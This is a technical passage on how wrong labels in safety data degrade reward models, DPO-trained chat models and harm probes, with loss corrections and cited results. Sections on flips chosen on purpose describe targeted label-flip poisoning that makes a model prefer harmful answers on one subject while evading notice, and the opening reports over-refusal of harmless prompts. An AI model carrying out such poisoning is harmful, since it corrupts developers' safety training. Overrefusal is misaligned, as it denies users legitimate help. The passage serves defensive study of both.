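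Correct labels can cause over-refusal too. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few hundred safety examples made LLaMA models much safer, but that too many made them refuse harmless prompts that looked like unsafe ones. False-unsafe labels would make this worse, because annotators are most likely to put them on the same kind of prompt. Tests that count only harmful replies cannot reveal the problem, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A developer can detect it by also testing the model on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, with hand-checked labels.

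## Swapped preference pairs in reward models and DPO

A swapped pair trains the model to prefer the wrong response. The damage depends on how strongly the pair counteracts the correct pairs around it, which the loss function determines.

### From comparisons to a loss

Most preference learning relies on a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

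P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Developers train a reward model to output such scores by minimizing the average of −log σ(m) over preference pairs, where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. They then use reinforcement learning to train a chat model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty of strength β discourages the chat model from moving away from a *reference model*, which is usually the chat model before this stage.

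*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the DPO loss from the same setup. If the reward were known, the best chat model under the penalty would give each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore minimizes the same loss, −log σ(m), with

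m = β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)],

where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. This *scaled margin* starts at zero and grows as the model shifts toward the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

### The pull of a swapped pair

For a correctly labeled pair with margin m, the loss is −log σ(m). Its slope is −σ(−m), so training pushes the margin up with weight σ(−m). If the labels are swapped and m is still the margin in the true order, the loss becomes −log σ(−m), and training pushes the margin down with weight σ(m).

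| Scaled margin in the true order | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a swapped pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At the start of training, correct and swapped pairs have equal weight in the gradient. As the model learns the true order, correct pairs lose weight because the model already predicts them, while swapped pairs gain weight. At a margin of 2, one swapped pair offsets about seven correct ones.

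Suppose a share ε of many similar pairs are swapped, and the model cannot tell which, so all of them have the same margin. The two pulls balance when (1 − ε)σ(−m) = εσ(m). Since σ(m)/σ(−m) = e^m, this happens at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

At a flip rate of 10%, the margin's balance point is 2.20, where the model gives the true order a probability of 90%. At 20%, the balance point is 1.39 and the probability is 80%. Without swapped pairs there is no balance point, and the margin keeps growing until training stops.

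This formula applies only to pairs with a clear right answer. If careful annotators would prefer the better response 70% of the time, the margin settles at 0.85 without flips and at 0.49 with a 20% flip rate.

In DPO, the limit on the margin also limits how far the model's behavior can change. With a flip rate of ε, training can multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by at most ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β). Suppose a model is initially 100 times as likely to give a particular set of burglary instructions as a particular refusal. With β = 0.5 and a flip rate of 20%, training can multiply the refusal's odds by at most 16, so the instructions remain at least six times as likely. With β = 0.1 and the same flip rate, the limit is about a million, so the refusal can become about 10,000 times as likely as the instructions.

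A large model can get around the limit by memorizing individual pairs. The margins of correct pairs then keep growing, while those of swapped pairs turn negative. The model may then apply what it learned from the swapped pairs to similar prompts.

### Reward models that keep the order but lose confidence

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models after flipping a share of the pairs at random. They used the two safety datasets HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and two general chat datasets, UltraFeedback and LMSYS. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the chosen response got the higher score. It changed little until 30% to 40% of the training pairs were flipped. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept at 30%:

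| Starting model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (350 million parameters) | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| TinyLlama (1 billion) | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama-2 chat (7 billion) | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means an accuracy of 63%, which loses about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would leave it at 55%. The largest losses were for the base version of Llama-2 on the two safety datasets. It may have memorized more of the flipped pairs than the smaller models. The chat version probably did better on HH-RLHF because its developer had already trained it on part of that dataset.

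As the flip rate rose, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. This follows from the balance formula, since at a flip rate of 30% even a clear pair gets a predicted probability of 70%, and less clear pairs are closer to 50%. On UltraFeedback, models trained on the original labels were overconfident, so the shift improved calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

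Probabilities moved toward one half faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. Pairs of almost equally good responses could have the same effect, and Shen and colleagues also found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback.

A reward model's accuracy can stay the same while its reward signal weakens, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. With β = 0.5 and a score difference of 3, training can multiply the odds of the better response by about 400. If flipping 30% of the pairs reduces the difference to its balance point of 0.85, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but training can multiply the odds by only about 5.

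Some training methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescale the scores. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and divides their score differences by the spread of scores within the group. This restores the size of the signal but enlarges the random errors in the scores by the same factor.

### How preference noise changes the trained model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how preference noise affects the final model. They used DPO with β = 0.5 to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. They took a larger reward model's ranking of each pair as the true order, so they could set the noise rate exactly. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which that reward model scored the trained model's response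 higher than the starting model's.

Each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%. The data formula for uniform flips gives a similar curve.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random flips, flips that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, and mistakes by an inaccurate reward model. All three did similar damage at the same noise rate. But none concentrated the errors on one subject, so the result does not cover annotators who consistently miss veiled threats.

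Increasing β did not help and sometimes made the results worse. This fits the limit on the odds, since a larger β reduces how far a given set of noisy pairs can move the model. Keeping only pairs with a large score difference helped against the two kinds of noise that mostly affected close pairs. But the same reward model selected these pairs and defined the correct labels, and a developer would not have that model.

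Newer experiments also show that DPO is sensitive to noise. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of pairs reduced DPO's win rate on a general chat benchmark by 8.7%. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depended on the text. Accuracy fell sharply as flips increased, and DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, were the most sensitive methods.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct safety test in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They flipped up to 40% of the pairs in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF, trained two small models on it with DPO and tested them on clean data. Without added flips, DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's safety win rate from 44.9% to 73.7%. DPO's win rates fell markedly as the flip rate rose.

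Errors that a reward model learns from noisy labels can also affect a chat model trained with it. Pan and colleagues flipped some PKU-SafeRLHF labels and trained reward models on single responses labeled by severity, some with ordinary training and some with a method designed for noisy labels. They then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The noise-resistant method cut the reward model's squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, but raised the chat model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, only from 0.727 to 0.745. In a similar test with Qwen3-8B, *CleanRM* (2026) reports a larger gain from the same method, from 0.665 to 0.727. Pan and colleagues did not train a chat model with rewards from unflipped labels, so the correction may have recovered only part of the safety lost to the noise.

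### Pairs with two harmful responses

A pair can be in the right order even though both responses are harmful, as in most of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that Kumar and colleagues sampled. DPO may still make both responses less likely, because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The ratio has risen from 1 to 100, so the loss has improved. The lost probability, about 19 percentage points, goes to other responses, and the pair doesn't determine whether those are refusals.

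*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. In one experiment, the researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never" to a single prompt. During training, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because "No" and "Never" are similar. Training moves the model's internal activation in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels the negative meaning that the two words share. The remainder may have little in common with "No" and can point toward "Yes". Longer responses show the same effect, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected responses both became much less likely on test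 data too.

Displacement can make a model less safe even when every label is correct. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss to keep the chosen response likely. Such a term would be a mistake for pairs in which both responses are harmful, because it would train the model to copy the chosen one.

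The PKU-SafeRLHF experiments by Yang, Tao and colleagues illustrate the difference between copying and comparing. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model classified as unsafe, with no flips added:

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 70.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 69.9% | 26.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled Qwen's share of unsafe replies, presumably because the model learned to imitate harmful responses that annotators had preferred to worse ones. DPO, which used the comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, reduced the share in both models. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs from the same dataset produced a better reward model for safety than 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

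One remedy is to combine comparisons with a separate safety label for each response. SafeDPO, a method described in *BSO* (2026), reverses a pair if the chosen response is labeled unsafe and the rejected one safe. It keeps the original order if both are labeled unsafe. If both responses in a correctly ordered pair are harmful, mislabeling only the worse one as safe makes SafeDPO reverse the pair.

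Kumar and colleagues instead used only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. They ran DPO on three models whose built-in refusals had been removed. On average, harmful replies to three sets of harmful requests fell from 85% to 23.5%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 2%.

Kumar and colleagues did not run DPO on the unfiltered pairs, so they could not measure how much the filtering helped. The closest comparison is with their larger set of BeaverTails pairs:

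| | Filtered pairs | BeaverTails pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs used for training | about 7,400 | about 36,300 |
| Harmful replies, Llama-3-8B | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| Harmful replies, Qwen3-8B | 38.1% | 58.5% |
| Test pairs ranked correctly, Llama-3-8B | 88.9% | 63.2% |
| Test pairs ranked correctly, Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 61.0% |

Both models did much worse with nearly five times as much data. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, and the way they built the pairs would have repeated any labeling error across several pairs. Three safe and three unsafe answers to a question give nine pairs, so if one of the "safe" answers is actually harmful, three of the nine pairs contain two harmful answers.

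Label errors are probably not the whole explanation. At the error rates estimated earlier for a balanced version of BeaverTails, a perfect model would agree with the labels on about 87% of the test pairs. Kumar and colleagues counted a pair as correctly ranked if the safe response had the higher total probability, which disadvantages longer responses. This could have lowered the scores on BeaverTails if its safe responses are often longer than its unsafe ones.

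The filtered results may also be somewhat too favorable, because GPT-4o-mini both selected the pairs and judged the replies. Harms it tends to miss could remain in the chosen responses and go uncounted in the test.

### Flips chosen on purpose

As with classifier labels, an attacker can reverse what a model learns about one subject by swapping a small share of the pairs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset are about poisons, and an attacker swaps 400 of them. The balance formula then gives a margin of −1.39 for poisons, so the model learns to prefer harmful responses about them, although only 4% of all pairs are wrong.

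An attacker can also choose pairs by their effect on training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyze simple models that score each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. The gradient weights σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, so swapping a pair changes its gradient by the same amount throughout training, β times the difference between the two responses' features. An attacker can calculate the effect of every swap before training begins, then pick the swaps with the largest effects or those that push the model toward a chosen goal. In a large language model the features change during training, so this calculation is only a guide.

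Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of 160,000 preference pairs, choosing those with the largest effect, and measured how far the DPO-trained model ended up from one trained on correct labels. Leaving out the highest-impact pairs reduced that distance by almost 90%, but doing so when there is no attack can discard useful pairs.

*SAFER* (2025) tested much smaller attacks on safety reward models, flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the pairs. It used a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features and chose which pairs to flip based on them. The reward models became worse at judging safety, but at some flip rates their scores for general chat stayed close to those of a model trained on unaltered data. Choosing pairs by their reward scores instead damaged both abilities, which would make the attack easier to notice.

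## Preference losses that correct for swapped pairs

A developer who knows how often annotators swap pairs can build that rate into the loss. The correction changes the loss on every pair so that the errors cancel on average, without identifying which pairs were swapped. Other methods either work without knowing the rate or estimate during training which pairs to distrust.

### An unbiased loss

In 2013, *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) showed how to rewrite any loss for two-way labels so that its average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels. For a preference pair, let L(observed) be the ordinary loss for the recorded order and L(reversed) the loss for the opposite order. The corrected loss has the form u·L(observed) + v·L(reversed). The recorded order is the true one with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the average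 is

[(1 − ε)u + εv]·L(true order) + [(1 − ε)v + εu]·L(wrong order).

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for u and v gives

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)·L(observed) − ε·L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

A pair with a scaled margin of 1 in the true order has a DPO loss of 0.31 in that order and 1.31 when swapped.

| Flip rate | Coefficient of L(observed) | Coefficient of L(reversed) | Corrected loss if the pair is correct | Corrected loss if it is swapped | Average |
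|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | −1.69 | 3.31 | 0.31 |

The average is right at both flip rates, but the individual values are much more spread out at the higher rate. Their standard deviation is about 2.4 at a flip rate of 0.4, compared with 0.4 at a flip rate of 0.1. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss never is, so the −1.69 is not a mistake.

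A preference pair needs only one flip rate because the order of the responses doesn't matter, but a harm classifier needs two. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) gives the general formula. With the transition matrix used earlier (a false-safe rate of 0.20 and a false-unsafe rate of 0.05), a text marked harmful gets 1.27 times the loss for "harmful" minus 0.27 times the loss for "safe". A text marked safe gets 1.07 times the loss for "safe" minus 0.07 times the loss for "harmful". This corrects the constant shift toward "safe", which extra data could not remove. But the developer has to know both rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* describes as the bottleneck for using such methods in practice.

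### Robust and conservative DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the unbiased loss to DPO and called the result *robust DPO*. They compared it with *conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell had proposed in 2023. Conservative DPO minimizes

(1 − ε)·L(observed) + ε·L(reversed).

This is a form of label smoothing, which trains the model to give the recorded order a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The formula differs from the unbiased loss mainly in one sign, but that sign reverses the effect. Let m be the margin in the recorded order. For DPO, L(reversed) is exactly L(observed) + m, so the two losses become

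robust DPO = L(observed) − m·ε/(1 − 2ε)

conservative DPO = L(observed) + m·ε.

Robust DPO adds a reward for large margins, and conservative DPO adds a penalty.

Robust DPO applies the reward to swapped pairs too, so it pushes harder in the wrong direction on them than plain DPO does. The table shows the push on the true-order margin when that margin is 2 and the flip rate is 40%. A positive number means the push is toward the better response.

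| Loss | Correct pair | Swapped pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.28 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Robust DPO | +2.12 | −2.88 | +0.12 |

Robust DPO adds 2 to the push from every pair. Because 60% of the pairs are correct and 40% are swapped, this adds a net 0.4 to the average push in the right direction. Swapped pairs reduce plain DPO's average push by the same 0.4, so robust DPO's average equals the push from clean data, +0.12.

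Conservative DPO stays biased. When ε matches the true flip rate, it acts on average like plain DPO with a flip rate of 2ε(1 − ε). If 20% of pairs are flipped, this effective rate is 32%, and the margin of a clear pair settles at 0.75 instead of plain DPO's 1.39. *ROPO* (2024) also proves with a counterexample that flips can change the model that minimizes the conservative loss. However, conservative DPO does better than plain DPO when a large model memorizes a swapped pair. Plain DPO keeps pushing the pair's true-order margin down, while conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 stops at −1.39.

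Robust DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as a pair's recorded margin grows. A model that can fit each pair separately can therefore lower the loss indefinitely by raising every recorded margin, including those of swapped pairs. The cancellation works only while correct and swapped pairs have to share the same margins.

Even then, the correction does not recover the information the flips destroyed. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for models that score responses with a weighted sum of fixed features. Under this bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as plain DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as for simple averaging.

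### Tests of robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the loss on film reviews. A version of GPT-2 large wrote four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier scored them from 0 to 1. The researchers paired the continuations, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and trained on 10,000 pairs after flipping 40% of them at random. They also trained reward models on these pairs and used the reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the average score of the reviews the trained models wrote.

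| Training data and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, conservative loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, unbiased loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With DPO, the unbiased loss fully made up for the swapped pairs. The conservative loss did worse than no correction with DPO, but better than no correction with PPO. Plain DPO's score fluctuated during training, from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 at the end.

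These were nearly ideal conditions for the unbiased loss. The flips were random, the researchers knew the exact rate, and they had removed the close pairs. For HH-RLHF, where nobody knows the rate, they tried four values of ε between 0.1 and 0.4 and got the best accuracy on test pairs with 0.1. They then measured how often a judge model preferred each trained model's response to the dataset's chosen one, and how much training had improved that win rate:

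| Loss | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO (ε = 0.1) | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO (ε = 0.1) | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The gains over plain DPO are modest. The comparison with conservative DPO favors robust DPO, because the researchers tuned ε for robust DPO and used the same value for conservative DPO. Both models are small and old by current standards. The test measured which response the judge preferred overall, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

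Later results are less favorable to robust DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with three passes through the data. At a flip rate of 40%, their own method, Hölder-DPO, scored 0.94, and robust DPO scored lower. In the original experiment, robust DPO had scored 0.99 after fewer than two passes. Memorization during the extra training may explain part of the drop. Fujisawa and colleagues also flipped 40% of the pairs in OASST1, a multilingual chat dataset, and trained two larger models. Robust DPO won 57.4% of comparisons with Ministral-8B and 59.9% with NeMo-12B, slightly less than plain DPO's 58.0% and 60.2%.

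### What a wrong flip rate does

*ROPO* notes that the guarantee for robust DPO holds only if the developer enters the true flip rate. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes a, the average loss is the same as plain DPO's would be at a flip rate of

(ε − a) / (1 − 2a).

When the assumed swap rate is too low, some noise remains. If 25% of pairs are swapped and the developer assumes 10%, the model learns as if 19% were swapped, which is still better than no correction.

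If the assumed rate is too high, the result is negative and the model becomes overconfident. Suppose the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%. If careful annotators would prefer one response 70% of the time, the model learns a preference of 77%. If they would prefer it more than 87.5% of the time, there is no balance point and the margin grows until training stops. A developer who is unsure of the rate should therefore choose a low value.

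Reinforcement learning can be less sensitive to wrong estimates of the error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to noisy yes-or-no rewards. It subtracts one estimated error rate from each reward and divides by one minus the sum of both rates. A wrong estimate shifts and rescales all the rewards for a prompt in the same way. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the shift cancels, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that the remaining error only changes the size of the update. However, if the two estimated rates add up to more than 1, the update reverses direction.

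### Discounting implausible pairs

Hölder-DPO, introduced earlier as a way to estimate the share of swapped pairs, does not need to know the flip rate in advance. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded order. The loss for one pair is

−(1 + γ)·p^γ + γ·p^(1+γ).

With the default setting, γ = 2, the loss becomes −3p² + 2p³. Its slope with respect to the margin gives each pair a weight of 6p²(1 − p)². This weight is small whenever the model is confident, whether or not the model agrees with the label. The table compares the weights of a swapped pair.

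| True-order margin | Plain DPO | Robust DPO (ε = 0.4) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.002 |

Fujisawa and colleagues call this fading *redescending*, a term from robust statistics, and prove that plain, conservative and robust DPO all lack it.

With γ = 2, random flips also cancel for a simpler reason. A pair's losses in the two orders always add up to −1, so the loss averaged over flips is (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss, minus a constant. The flips weaken the signal but do not move the minimum, as long as the flip rate ε is below one half.

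The drawback is that the loss ignores how strong a preference is. If careful annotators would prefer one response 55% of the time, the average update still favors that response no matter how strongly the model already prefers it, so with enough training the model becomes as certain as it would be about a unanimous choice. The loss also gives less weight to a correctly labeled pair when the model confidently ranks the two responses the wrong way. For example, if the model mistakes a disguised threat for a harmless reply, the loss would treat the correct label as an error.

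In the film-review test with 40% of preference labels flipped, the average score was 0.90 with γ = 1, 0.94 with γ = 2 and 0.96 with γ = 6. On OASST1 with the same flip rate, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons with Ministral-8B and 64.7% with NeMo-12B, about 5 points more than plain DPO. Cleaning the data worked better on HH-RLHF, where plain DPO trained on a filtered version beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original.

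### Keeping, reversing or neutralizing each pair

Hölder-DPO can only ignore a swapped pair. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to make use of it by training on the reversed order. PLC stands for posterior label correction. At each training step, the method compares a pair's margin in the recorded order with a running average and divides the difference by the typical spread. The result, z, determines how the method divides the pair among three treatments:

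- A high z favors *clean*, which applies the ordinary DPO loss.
- A strongly negative z favors *flip*, which applies the DPO loss for the opposite order.
- A z near zero favors *tie*, which applies a loss that keeps the margin small.

For example, if the three treatments start with equal weights, a pair with z = −1 gets 91% flip, 6% tie and 2% clean under the default settings. The first 7% of training uses only plain DPO, because early margins carry little information. The method then gradually mixes in the corrected loss, giving it more weight for pairs whose weights clearly favor one treatment.

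The method's weakness is that z measures a pair's margin relative to the average margin rather than zero. If the average margin is 2 and the spread is 1, a pair with a margin of 1 has a z of −1, and the method mostly reverses it even though the model's ranking matches the label. In one of their own tests, Cho and colleagues swapped 5% of the pairs, and the method favored flipping 26%. Some of the others were probably natural errors, but 26% is still high. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), PLC-DPO found nearly every swapped pair, but at most 37% of the pairs it flagged had been swapped.

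PLC-DPO nevertheless beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average when Cho and colleagues tested both methods in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its average win rate was 74% for models trained on the cleaned version of HH-RLHF and 61% for those trained on UltraFeedback, but only about 50% for two other datasets. The cleaned HH-RLHF data has unusually clear preferences, so correcting swapped pairs can hardly explain the large gain there. The method may also help by limiting how far training pushes the margins.

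Tests with deliberately swapped pairs give better evidence that the correction works. On the two datasets where PLC-DPO had only matched plain DPO, its win rate over plain DPO rose to 72% and 70% when both were trained with the same 30% of pairs swapped. On UltraFeedback, its win rate over plain DPO rose from 58% to 69% when the researchers replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally good responses. Harm datasets contain many near-ties, so this last result may matter more for safety than the results with swapped pairs.

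The benchmarks mostly measure general chat quality, and a reward model judged most of the comparisons. Cho and colleagues label one of the competing methods "rDPO" but cite a paper about response length for it, so its scores may not be for the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues.

### Leaving inconsistent labels unmatched

The reward model that Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, SelectiveRM, works on labels for single responses. It uses *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points. One set contains the labeled responses and the other contains the model's predictions. Matching response i with the prediction for response j costs

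(distance between the two texts)² + (loss between label i and prediction j).

The distance comes from a fixed text encoder. Suppose an annotator marked a set of burglary instructions safe, while nearly all similar texts are labeled "harmful" and the model predicts "harmful" for them. The "safe" label is a poor match for similar texts because the model's predictions disagree with it, and a poor match for safe texts because the distance is large. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share of the data, so it leaves out the labels that match worst and trains on the rest. The best share is about one minus the error rate, so the developer still needs to estimate the error rate.

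In the earlier test on PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM cut the squared error from 0.089 to 0.057, while a correction based on an estimated transition matrix cut it only to 0.083. Much of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out, since a version that had to match every label reached 0.072. The reward models were small networks trained on fixed activations, which limits what they can memorize. Fine-tuning a whole language model with this loss could give different results.

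### When errors depend on the text

Robust DPO assumes that every pair has the same chance of being swapped. If the chance varies between groups of pairs and the developer assumes a single rate a, the correction multiplies the distance between each group's flip rate and one half by 1/(1 − 2a). This lowers the effective noise in groups with mostly correct labels and raises it in groups with mostly wrong labels.

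In the earlier example, 80% of the pairs about poisons are swapped, and plain DPO's margin for poisons stops at −1.39. If the flip rate across the whole dataset is 20%, the correction in robust DPO with ε = 0.2 is exactly right on average, but it makes the model worse on poisons, the subject with the worst labels, by pushing that margin down without limit.

Methods that assess each pair have the same problem, because they rely on a model trained on the same labels. If most labels on veiled threats are wrong, Hölder-DPO gives less weight to the correct minority, PLC-DPO tends to reverse them, and SelectiveRM leaves them unmatched. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern.

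Less extreme patterns also cause problems. With 20% of pairs swapped at random, PLC-DPO gave a swapped pair a higher flip weight than an unswapped one 73% of the time. When Cho and colleagues swapped hard pairs instead, this fell to 49%, no better than chance. With 5% of pairs swapped, it was only 29%, so swapped pairs usually got lower flip weights than unswapped ones. They caution that some unswapped pairs also have wrong labels, so these figures understate how well the method works.

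*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated flips that depended on the responses' features. These flips pulled DPO toward the wrong direction in feature space much more than random flips do. The best method in the comparison, which gives each pair its own weight, lowered the angular error only from 0.591 to 0.566, and no method recovered the right direction when 40% of the pairs were flipped. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports better results from learning a separate flip probability for each pair. This method had the highest accuracy in its tests with text-dependent flips, while robust and conservative DPO resisted the flips only moderately.

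Separate flip rates are the right remedy in principle. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the unbiased loss to error rates that differ between texts, and the formula remains valid for rates above one half. With ε = 0.8 for the pairs about poisons, the coefficients become −0.33 for the recorded order and 1.33 for the reversed one. Training then treats those pairs as reversed, with a remaining flip rate of 20%. But the 0.8 has to come from outside the training data, for example from an expert who relabels a sample of pairs on each subject, because it can't be estimated from the swapped labels alone, whichever loss is used.

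## Linear probes trained and tested on wrong labels

A linear probe has only a few thousand parameters to learn, whereas fine-tuning and preference learning can change every weight in a model. With enough examples, the probe therefore cannot memorize many random labeling errors. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the developer may not notice them if the test labels contain them too.

### How a harm probe is fitted

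To build a harm probe, a developer runs the model on labeled texts and records the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the text. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights form a direction in activation space, and the total measures how far the text's activation lies along it.

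The simplest way to choose the weights is to take the difference between the mean activations of texts marked harmful and those marked safe. Least squares picks the weights whose scores come closest to the labels, coded as +1 and −1. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and minimizes cross-entropy, as a harm classifier does.

The usual measure of a probe is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

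### Why class-dependent errors do not turn the direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation of truly harmful texts and μ₀ that of truly harmless ones. Let a be the share of wrong labels among texts marked harmful, and b the share among texts marked safe. If errors depend only on the true class, the mislabeled texts are on average like the rest of their class, so

average of texts marked harmful = (1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀

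average of texts marked safe = bμ₁ + (1 − b)μ₀.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference of means = (1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The wrong labels shorten the probe's direction without changing where it points. The estimated transition matrix for BeaverTails gave a = 0.148 and b = 0.116 for a balanced corpus, so the direction keeps 1 − a − b = 73.6% of its length. A probe ranks texts in the same order whatever the length of its direction, so with unlimited data these errors would not lower its true AUROC. The length does matter when a developer uses the same direction for steering.

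The threshold is less robust to wrong labels. A natural choice is the midpoint between the two averages. Wrong labels move it toward the harmless side by (a − b)/2 of the distance between μ₀ and μ₁. With the BeaverTails figures, the shift is less than 2% of that distance. But in the imaginary corpus where only 10% of texts were harmful, a was 0.36 and b was 0.023, so the midpoint moves by 17% of the distance and the probe flags more harmless texts.

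Least squares gives a similar result. Its weights are

w = Var(x)⁻¹ Cov(x, ỹ),

where x is the activation and ỹ the observed label. The first factor, the spread of the activations, does not involve the labels. With a false-safe rate of α and a false-unsafe rate of β, the expected label is (1 − α − β)y + (β − α). The constant has no effect on a covariance, so

Cov(x, ỹ) = (1 − α − β) Cov(x, y).

Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the direction again stays the same. The factor differs from the one for the difference of means because α and β measure errors within each true class, while a and b measure them within each labeled group. In the imaginary corpus, the difference of means keeps 62% of its length and the least-squares weights keep 75%.

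### Logistic regression and small samples

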